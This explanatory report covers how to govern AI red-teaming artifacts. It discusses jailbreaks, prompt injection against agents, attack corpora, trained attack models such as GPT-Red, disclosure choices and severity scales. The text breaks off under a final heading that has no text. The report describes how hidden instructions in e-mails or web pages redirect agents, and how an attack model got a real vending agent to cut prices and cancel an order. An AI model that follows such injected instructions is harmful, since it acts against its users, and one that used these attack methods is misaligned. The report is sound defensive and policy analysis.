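# Governing the Attack Models and Attack Datasets That AI Red Teaming Produces

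## What red teaming produces

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, in its owner's interest, to find its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to US military simulations of the 1960s, designed to anticipate Soviet threats. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use it to test their products. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure, a definition that *STAR* (2024) adopts.

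Both people and software do red teaming. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes campaigns in which the company gives outside experts access to one or more versions of a model, then turns their findings into automated tests that it can rerun on later models. Automated red teaming produces far more attacks, though it has tended to repeat the same few tactics. Either way, the work produces successful prompts, programs that write more of them, models trained to attack, and logs of the target model's answers. An attack artifact is anything of this kind that can be used in another attack, and most will work for anyone who has them.

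### The attacks and how testers score them

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests and often add filters. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what those safeguards should block. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes it as a direct attack because the attacker is the person typing. Prompt injection targets AI agents, which read web pages, e-mails or files and act on a user's behalf. The attacker hides instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them against its user's wishes. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The underlying flaw is hard to remove because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

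How widely a jailbreak can be used depends on whether it is universal and whether it is transferable. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, and a transferable one works on models other than the one it was found on.

Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack achieves its goal. To calculate it, they apply the attack to each request in a list of harmful requests, have a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) mark each of the target's responses 1 or 0, and average the marks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that rates from different studies often cannot support the comparisons people draw from them. Studies use different requests and give attackers different resources, and some count a single try per request while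 others count the best of many. The number of tries alone can greatly change the rate. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, an attack would succeed at least once in fifty tries about 92% of the time.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harmfulness. They then ran eight judges from that literature on identical outputs. On 520 responses from one attack on one model, the judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human's labels gave 5.0%. Some judges count any response that is not a refusal as a success, and others count only text that could plausibly do harm. Anyone who wants to restrict artifacts above a certain success rate would first have to specify the judge, the requests and the number of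 tries.

### Two papers from 2022

In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to attack another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their "red" model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier marked the answers for offensiveness. With no special training, the red model drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 in total. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when the classifier rated a reply more likely to be offensive, and the rate passed 40%.

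The gain came with a loss of variety. The training included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which kept the questions varied. At the lowest penalty tested, 78% of the questions shared one word, because the model kept repeating a trick that worked. With a somewhat higher penalty, its questions were about as varied, and about as hard to handle, as those of paid human adversaries.

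Perez and colleagues also noted that outsiders could use the method to attack commercial models automatically and at scale. Attackers need only one success, and attacks found on one model often transfer to another. Old attacks that fail to transfer can still serve as training data for new ones. The paper lists four advantages that internal red teams have over outsiders: they face no query limits, have full access to the model and its training data, know things about the model that the public does not, and can find and fix flaws before release. Perez and colleagues thought the last advantage was perhaps the most important, and conceded that keeping a model's details secret might offer only limited protection.

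Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described a much more labour-intensive effort at the AI company Anthropic, which paid 324 US crowdworkers to try to make chatbots behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic used such choices to train a model that scores harm. The project produced 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic released publicly with the conversations attached.

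The paper gives reasons both for and against releasing the dataset, which is rare. The reasons for release were the value of a norm of openness, the dataset's uses in building safety classifiers and automated red teaming, the good experience with a smaller dataset of the same kind, and the cost of collecting the data. The crowdworkers' pay alone came to at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, so few other groups could have afforded it. The reasons against release were that someone could use the dialogues to train a deliberately harmful model, that the data might expose unknown weaknesses in deployed systems, that offensive text might hurt readers, and that personal details might slip past the filter. The paper also lists the risk of bad press for Anthropic if people publicized the nastiest examples.

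Avoiding embarrassment and protecting the public are both reasons for secrecy, and an outsider who sees only a refusal to publish cannot tell which one led to it. Ganguli and colleagues consulted academic experts and representatives of three other companies, who mostly favoured release, but still wrote that they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum.

### Kinds of artifact

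A single prompt is the least reusable artifact. Hired testers, academics and hobbyists all write them. A working jailbreak shows the developer a flaw, and the developer can later use it to check that the repair holds. An outsider can copy it without skill, but a prompt that extracts one answer from one model stops being useful to them once the developer fixes the flaw. A universal jailbreak that transfers to other models is much more useful. So is a jailbreak for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair copies already in circulation.

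Companies and research groups produce most attack corpora, which are stored collections of such prompts. They use them to compare models, train filters and check that old weaknesses have not returned. How much a corpus helps an outsider depends heavily on its contents. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) released *ClearHarm*, a set of 179 questions about weapons that any public chatbot should refuse. The questions have no jailbreak attached and are too few to train on, so an attacker learns very little from them. Records of successful attacks can help an attacker more. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), which describes a system that accumulates such records, says they may contain reusable strategies and calls for treating them as "sensitive red-team artifacts".

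Attacks that no longer work can still help train new attack models. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that prompts from a different Anthropic dataset of human attempts were unlikely to draw an unsafe reply directly. So they had a language model convert each prompt into a goal and a scoring rule, and trained an attack model on those. This supports the 2022 warning about old attacks as training data, though here OpenAI's own researchers reused them.

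Attack-generating code stays useful longer than a list of attacks because much of it adjusts to the target's replies. Academic groups and security specialists write it, and a developer can run it on every new version of a model. The popular open-source framework garak pairs "probes" that try to elicit a given kind of bad behaviour with "detectors" that check whether it occurred. Outsiders can run such code on any model they can query. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which presents one such automated system, acknowledges that people could use the system to develop harmful attacks.

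An attack model puts the skill of jailbreaking into a form that people can copy. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA started from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that had already undergone safety training. They gave it goals in plain language and rewarded it when its attacks worked. It got better at achieving both the goals it had practised and goals it had never seen. Such a model can supply defenders with fresh attacks suited to each new target, which is why OpenAI trained its own attack model, GPT-Red (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). An outsider with a copy of such a model would need to know what they wanted, but very little about jailbreaking.

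A target model whose safeguards have been trained away answers harmful requests without any attack. Developers and outside evaluators have good reason to work with models without safeguards. OpenAI notes that testing a model before it has safeguards can help show what new risks its abilities bring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning (further training by someone with bad intentions). An outsider could use the resulting model immediately, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that open-weight models may help attackers find flaws in similar closed ones.

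Many such models are already public without red teams having leaked them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original repositories of models without guardrails and 8,164 redistributions, and cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. An artifact's marginal uplift is what it lets an attacker do beyond what other available means already allow. Another copy of a model that others have already stripped of its guardrails probably adds little, but a stripped copy of a leading closed model would have no public equivalent.

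Transcripts fall outside this ordering. Every red-teaming exercise produces them, and reviewers need them to judge whether an attack succeeded and how bad the result was. The hazard is in the model's answers, which a reader can use without access to a model and which remain usable after the model is fixed. Holders may not know which transcripts are dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, were unsure whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to evaluate replies about explosives or drugs.

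### Dual use and information hazards

All of these artifacts are dual-use, meaning that each can serve both protective and harmful purposes. The term is also used in the oversight of pathogen research. Artifacts are dual-use to different degrees, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes releases that only document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

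The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a second concept, the information hazard, in *Information Hazards* (2011). It is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Several of his subtypes fit red teaming well. Specific data can be hazardous, and a jailbreak corpus or the weights of an attack model would count. A general idea can also be hazardous even without details, such as the news that a certain kind of attack is possible. So can drawing attention to particular methods, because a paper that ranks attack methods shortens an attacker's search even if every method was already public. Bostrom also warns that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can advertise its value.

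He also considers people who produce the hazard themselves. A country that develops a new weapon may later face copies of it, so it is sometimes better off not developing the weapon. In its account of its own testing, OpenAI concedes that red teaming can create information hazards, and recommends control of information, strict access rules and responsible disclosure.

### What a holder can do

Publishing, which Anthropic chose in 2022, is the most open option and the only one that can't be reversed. A holder can also tell the affected developers before publishing, as *AutoRedTeamer* did with the flaws it found. Gated access limits release to people who identify themselves and accept conditions, though the requirements vary in strictness. *AutoRed* (2025) offers a dataset of adversarial instructions, filtered to remove the most sensitive content, and requires only agreement to a responsible-use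 policy.

A company can also keep the artifact in-house. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes GPT-Red as an internal system. An artifact kept this way can still be stolen, and outsiders can't check the company's claims about it. Destroying the artifact after use ends the risk of theft from that company, but the company can then no longer use it to retest later models. The last option is never to build the artifact, which is Bostrom's case of holding back. The defender then misses whatever the artifact would have found, and nobody is protected if others build the same thing.

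Holders can mix these choices within one project. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a paper on training one AI agent to jailbreak another, planned to provide its code openly and released full transcripts for open-weight targets, but withheld the specific attacks that had succeeded against commercial systems. The researchers themselves decided what to release, as Anthropic's researchers had four years earlier. It remains unsettled which artifacts, if any, need which restrictions, and whether the people who made them should decide.

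## What attackers and defenders gain from a released attack

How tightly an attack artifact should be restricted depends on what its release would change, which has to be judged separately for attackers and defenders. A jailbreak gives nothing new to an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere, or to a developer who already knows about the flaw.

### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is what a released attack lets attackers do beyond what they could already do with search engines, public hacking tools, weaker chatbots and downloadable models. An assessor sets that baseline first, and a different baseline can reverse the verdict. The field has not agreed on which one to use, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice an open question.

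Attackers can gain scale and speed as well as knowledge. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the increase in scale and speed "throughput uplift". An expert who learns nothing from a jailbroken model may still use it to attack more targets in a day.

The main question in a June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was marginal uplift, or how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The finding led the US government to restrict access to the model. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including the small Claude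 Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they lacked. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, described the severity as still contested in late June. But Anthropic used the right kind of test, which is to try the task that the jailbreak unlocked on whatever else an attacker could use.

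An attack's uplift depends partly on how universal it is and whether it transfers between models. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests that it blocks only as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. A harmful project usually takes several steps, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to help with all of them. Transfer matters because an attack released against an obscure model may also work on a prominent one. In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on the most advanced systems.

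How long a released attack keeps working depends mostly on whether someone can fix the target. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. By June 30, eighteen days after the government's order, Anthropic had a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Google has said that such problems need long-term, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Neither view helps with open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies already released.

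An attacker needs skill both to get a jailbreak to work and to use the answer. Copying a prompt removes most of the skill needed for the jailbreak, but using the answer takes as much skill as before. If a jailbroken model gives ten answers and two are right, an attacker who can't tell which two gains much less than an expert who can.

Attackers can already download thousands of uncensored models, which lowers the uplift of every jailbreak. Weakly protected commercial models have the same effect, since an attacker refused by one model can try another. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models with an automated toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 across every domain tested, or $24 for hacking alone, and at under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI did not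 find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for either would cost more than $14,000.

On those figures, publishing a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 saves an attacker about $58 and some effort. Publishing one for Fable 5 saves far more, but the attacker benefits only to the extent that Fable 5 gives better help than models anyone can already break or download. The argument that free uncensored models make secrecy pointless holds for every task those models do well, but not for tasks that only the best closed models can do.

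### When publication helps attackers more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), the most careful general treatment of the question, predates chatbots. It responded to an argument over GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text, and it called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics drew on the same field. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that defenders could study it. The team published the code, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own. At first people had to e-mail the team for the larger versions, but it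 released those too after some months. Grover resembled today's attack models, and the case for releasing it was much the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software would carry over to AI. To judge what attackers gain from a release, they suggested considering whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and whether they could apply it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it themselves.

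Who a release helps depends on its form. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and trained weights help people who could not have paid for the training. By the same reasoning, ready-made jailbreaks and attack models help people with little skill.

To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have found the flaw themselves, how many more people will work on a remedy as a result, whether an effective remedy exists, and how hard it is to spread. By these criteria, defenders gain a lot from the publication of software flaws. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw entirely and that computers install automatically. Attackers would often have found the flaw anyway. Defenders gain much less when the flaw is in a lock. In 2003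 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Defenders gain least from published nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Its main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason applies only partly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak for a hosted model resembles a flaw in a website, which the owner can repair centrally. A jailbreak for an open-weight model is closer to the master-key problem, but harder to fix because nobody knows who holds copies of the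 model.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that a paper changes little because someone else will soon publish the same thing, or because the literature already contains most of it. They recommend that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This bears on the argument from uncensored models. Material that is already out and can't be recalled belongs in the baseline, but if every research group treats its next release as harmless because of the previous ones, the groups together raise the baseline that each of them cites. The framework counts only effects on security and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a release that counts as harmful under it could still be worth making.

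### Two severity scales

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 turn considerations like these into ratings. CNAS published one on June 26 for the US government to use when someone reports a jailbreak. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, while CNAS's could apply to any kind of harm.

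| What assessors judge | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the unlocked help | Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the content is, from minor or already available to severe and otherwise out of reach |
| Range | Breadth: how many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | Universality: one prompt, many in one domain, or many across domains |
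| Length of the interaction | No separate axis | Depth: a single exchange, a longer conversation, or extended work by an AI agent |
| Effort | Ease of weaponization: how much work and prompting skill a real attack takes | No separate axis |
| Availability | Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |
| Result | A level from 0 to 4 | No number; the government matches its response to the assessment |

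On Anthropic's scale, assessors score each axis, add the scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives no capability gain rates CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Reasons for raising it include the lack of a near-term fix and the discovery of a single very serious flaw in widely used software. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a publicly shared prompt that disables safe behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, drawn from common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

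Three more of Anthropic's examples use Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that set off a wave of attacks in December 2021. In two of them, Anthropic supposes that a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month and that no other tool can, and it rates the jailbreak as more severe. In the third, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain and the severity level are both zero. The rating changes even though the model does the same thing, because it depends on what other tools can do. A rating therefore needs a date, and someone has to revise it as those tools improve.

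Publishing a jailbreak raises its score on one axis of both Anthropic's draft scale and CNAS's scale. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. CNAS's diffusion axis rises from a single sophisticated team, to less capable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique, to an openly published prompt. Researchers therefore have an intermediate choice, because a paper can describe a method without printing a prompt that works. But giving confidential jailbreaks lower scores also gives companies a reason to keep them secret, because doing so makes their own records look better.

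Neither scale has an axis for whether anyone can fix the target. Anthropic leaves that to the assessors' discretion, and CNAS omits it. The omission may not matter much for hosted models, but whether anyone can fix the target is the most important fact when the model is open-weight.

A further objection concerns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic used as its model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that CVSS scores severity without regard to whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. It cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random, and notes that the US cybersecurity agency has since stopped using CVSS to set federal repair deadlines. The severity of a jailbreak also depends on where it is used, since the same one is a nuisance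 on a customer-service chatbot but a serious threat on an agent that controls a company's live systems. Still, Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had also proposed a CVSS-style rating.

### Exposure over time

A severity level describes a jailbreak at one moment. The harm it does also depends on how many attackers have it and how long it keeps working. A rough way to combine these is:

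Exposure = attackers holding the attack × harm rate per attacker-day × days until fixed

The numbers in the table below are invented. The harm rate is 1 throughout, and the 20 attackers in the private cases discover the attack independently.

| Route (invented numbers) | Attackers | Days until fixed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Private report, developer acts | 20 | 30 | 600 |
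| Private report, developer ignores it | 20 | 365 | 7,300 |

In this case, publication puts pressure on the developer and so brings a much faster fix, but it also gives the attack to fifty times as many attackers. A private report does less damage than publication if the developer fixes the flaw within 250 days, and more if the fix takes longer or never comes. Some reports are never answered, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. A private report with a deadline, after which the researcher publishes, would limit the damage from an unresponsive developer.

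Marginal uplift scales the harm rate, so if uncensored models already supply 95% of what the jailbreak offers, every figure in the last column falls to a twentieth of its value and the order of the three routes stays the same. The order can change if attackers differ in ability. Suppose the 20 who find the attack unaided are experts, each doing ten times the harm of someone who copies it. Public release then gives 980 copyists and 20 experts five days, for an exposure of 5,900. The private report gives the 20 experts thirty days, for an exposure of 6,000. The case for publishing is therefore strongest where the attackers who would do the most harm probably have the attack already.

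If the model is downloadable, nobody can recall it. Its developer can issue a repaired version, but anyone can keep the old one, so the count of days never ends. After one year, releasing the attack publicly has led to an exposure of 365,000, compared with 7,300 for the private route, and the gap widens every day. However, people who have an open-weight model can train away its safeguards and don't need a jailbreak, so the harm rate attributable to the jailbreak may be close to zero. The jailbreak is still dangerous if it also works on closed models.

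The formula leaves out what other defenders gain. If five companies' models share the flaw, a private report to one company gets only that company started on a fix.

### Evidence from software and from real misuse

Researchers have measured these quantities much better for software than for AI. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that exploited a software flaw before its public disclosure. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite these results, since secrecy left a few attackers undisturbed for most of a year and disclosure drew in many more. But the study included only flaws that attackers were already exploiting, so it can't show how often an undisclosed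 flaw is unknown to attackers.

A fix can take years to reach every vulnerable copy of a piece of software. Log4j's maintainers patched the Log4Shell flaw soon after its discovery, yet IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?* cites a US government estimate that finding and repairing every vulnerable copy will take at least a decade. IBM also recorded a 34% rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities from 2020 to 2021, which it attributes mainly to Log4Shell. Hosted AI models are easier to repair because a company can update one central system. Open-weight models are harder to repair than Log4j because users who like the old behaviour have no reason to install the fix.

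The main study of publicly shared jailbreaks is now dated. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen et al., 2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against then-current OpenAI models, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. With 1,000 attackers, 240 days instead of the five in the invented example would give public release an exposure of 240,000. Publicity does not guarantee a quick fix, although developers in 2023 had far weaker defences and probably less reason to hurry.

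There is some evidence of criminal use, but it is thin. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in hacking. Dangerous people evidently want jailbreaks and can use them, but these cases don't show how many of those jailbreaks come from red teaming. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not trace either group's methods to anything a red team released, and hobbyist forums are an equally plausible source.

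### How scarce universal jailbreaks are

A released universal jailbreak is worth more to attackers if they would struggle to find one themselves. In January 2026, it looked as though they might struggle. CNAS reports that testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts, although they did find narrower ones.

Later results point the other way. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5. Within hours it had a version that worked in single exchanges, and within days it had extended it to longer agent tasks. At the end of June Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it evidently did not count the institute's jailbreak as universal. The term has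 no single threshold. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while Anthropic has written elsewhere of techniques that extract detailed and accurate information for a majority of questions.

Whether a search finds a jailbreak can depend heavily on who is looking. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Five days after that result appeared, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. These findings can both be true because the toolkit recombines known techniques, and its prices are estimated for an attacker who makes little effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models.

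Single failures remain more common than universal ones, even in the newest models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security startup Gray Swan, reports the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026 that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Those figures will probably never reach zero. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt.

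Universal jailbreaks for the best-protected models are thus hard for amateurs to find and much easier for expert teams. The people who gain most from the release of one are those in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, which is wide because using a finished jailbreak takes so little skill. Even when a red team finds a jailbreak in six hours, its success is weak evidence that ordinary attackers already have the same one, because few of them are as skilled as the team.

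### What defenders gain

A developer can immediately use a working attack to train both its model and its classifiers. Anthropic runs one set of classifiers during conversations to block dangerous uses and a more powerful set afterwards to detect attempted and successful jailbreaks. Examples of real attacks improve both sets, and if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, a handful may be enough to stop a whole family of attacks. In that case, adding examples to a corpus soon brings defenders little extra benefit, while an attacker may want only the one prompt in it that still works.

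Each repair also has a drawback for legitimate users. The classifier that stopped the Amazon technique flags innocent requests more often during ordinary programming. Resilient Cyber's author set off a classifier while using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, and had to continue with an older model. If a developer answers every released jailbreak by widening what it blocks, more legitimate requests will be blocked, including those from security researchers.

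Attacks are also useful as tests, but stored attacks become less useful over time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that defences which looked strong against fixed sets of attacks mostly failed once attackers adapted to them. A developer that passes last year's corpus therefore knows only that it has fixed the problems that corpus tests for. Public test sets also leak into training data, which is why Gray Swan draws its attacks from public competitions but keeps its test items private. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks.

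Artifacts that adapt to a defence, such as attack-generating code and attack models, test it best, and they are the most useful to an attacker for the same reason. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar case with Grover, a model that generates news articles. Its makers could use it to train a detector of machine-written news, but when they filtered its output through a detector, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as one reason not to release a detection system freely.

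Most of these benefits do not depend on the public having the attack. The target's developer needs the working text, as do other developers whose models share the flaw. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an agreement to share such information, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish how much they use it. Governments and customers mainly need to know how well each model holds up, which they can learn from a price or a failure rate without seeing the prompts. Large companies are also the defenders most likely to have found a flaw on their own, as Shevlane and Dafoe observed of technology firms in 2020.

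Defenders who aren't told about attacks privately lose the most from secrecy. A small company that builds a product on an open-weight model, or an academic with an idea for a better safeguard, doesn't belong to an industry forum and may learn about an attack only from a public paper. Academics also help check whether a developer's fix works as well as the developer claims, which they can't do without the attack or something close to it.

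## Attack models kept inside the company that trained them

A company that trains an attack model can keep it in-house and release only the product it was used to harden. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with GPT-Red, an attack model that specialises in prompt injection. The protection this secrecy offers depends on how hard GPT-Red would be to rebuild from public information and how well OpenAI can contain it.

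### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defender models train together and each side faces harder opponents as the other improves. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time.

Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web or editing code, and a harmful goal for GPT-Red, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. GPT-Red may change only a limited part of what the defender will read, for example one e-mail or one search result. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules of the exercise, and a rejected attack earns nothing. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and also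 finishes its original task, so it can't score well by refusing to do anything.

Once the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow set of attacks, much as Perez and colleagues' red model had in 2022. OpenAI found that a varied group of defenders gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's weakness.

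Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red then wrote attacks for training GPT-5.6, which was rewarded for resisting them. For one set of attacks, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Earlier, weaker attack models had written training attacks for earlier products. OpenAI dates their first use to GPT-5.3 in its announcement but to GPT-5.2 in its paper.

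### What GPT-Red could break

OpenAI tested both indirect prompt injections and direct ones, which appear in the user's own message and are meant to override the instructions of the company running the product.

| Test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection, in OpenAI's copy of a 2025 public competition | GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, human red-teamers in 13% |
| The same competition scenarios | GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts |
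| OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | One sixth as many failures as OpenAI's best product of four months earlier |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | The target failed on 0.05% |
| Attacks, datasets and task types held back from training | GPT-5.6 | The target resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

GPT-Red outperforms people partly because it can practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could test drafts. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

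The 0.05% figure covers only direct injections from the attacker whose earlier attacks helped to train the target. Harder tests gave much higher failure rates. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, just under 23% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against GPT-5.6, compared with more than 90% against an older GPT-5 model. Someone who stole GPT-Red would therefore be able to attack OpenAI's newest model with some success, and older models still in use with much more.

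GPT-Red also worked against a live system. The company Andon Labs had built an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced GPT-Red.

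### What OpenAI withheld and what it published

OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that the malicious abilities it trained into the model stay away from people who would use them. SiliconANGLE reports that GPT-Red "is not a product and will not be released".

OpenAI nevertheless published a good deal. Its paper describes the training loop, the rewards and the kinds of task, and includes sample attacks with the responses of older and newer models. The samples include a class of attack discovered by early versions of GPT-Red, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that outside researchers found the same class at about the same time. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test of whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway, publishing it probably helped them little. But OpenAI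 had mostly fixed the problem in its newest model before publishing, and makers of other AI agents may have made less progress.

### Whether outsiders could rebuild it

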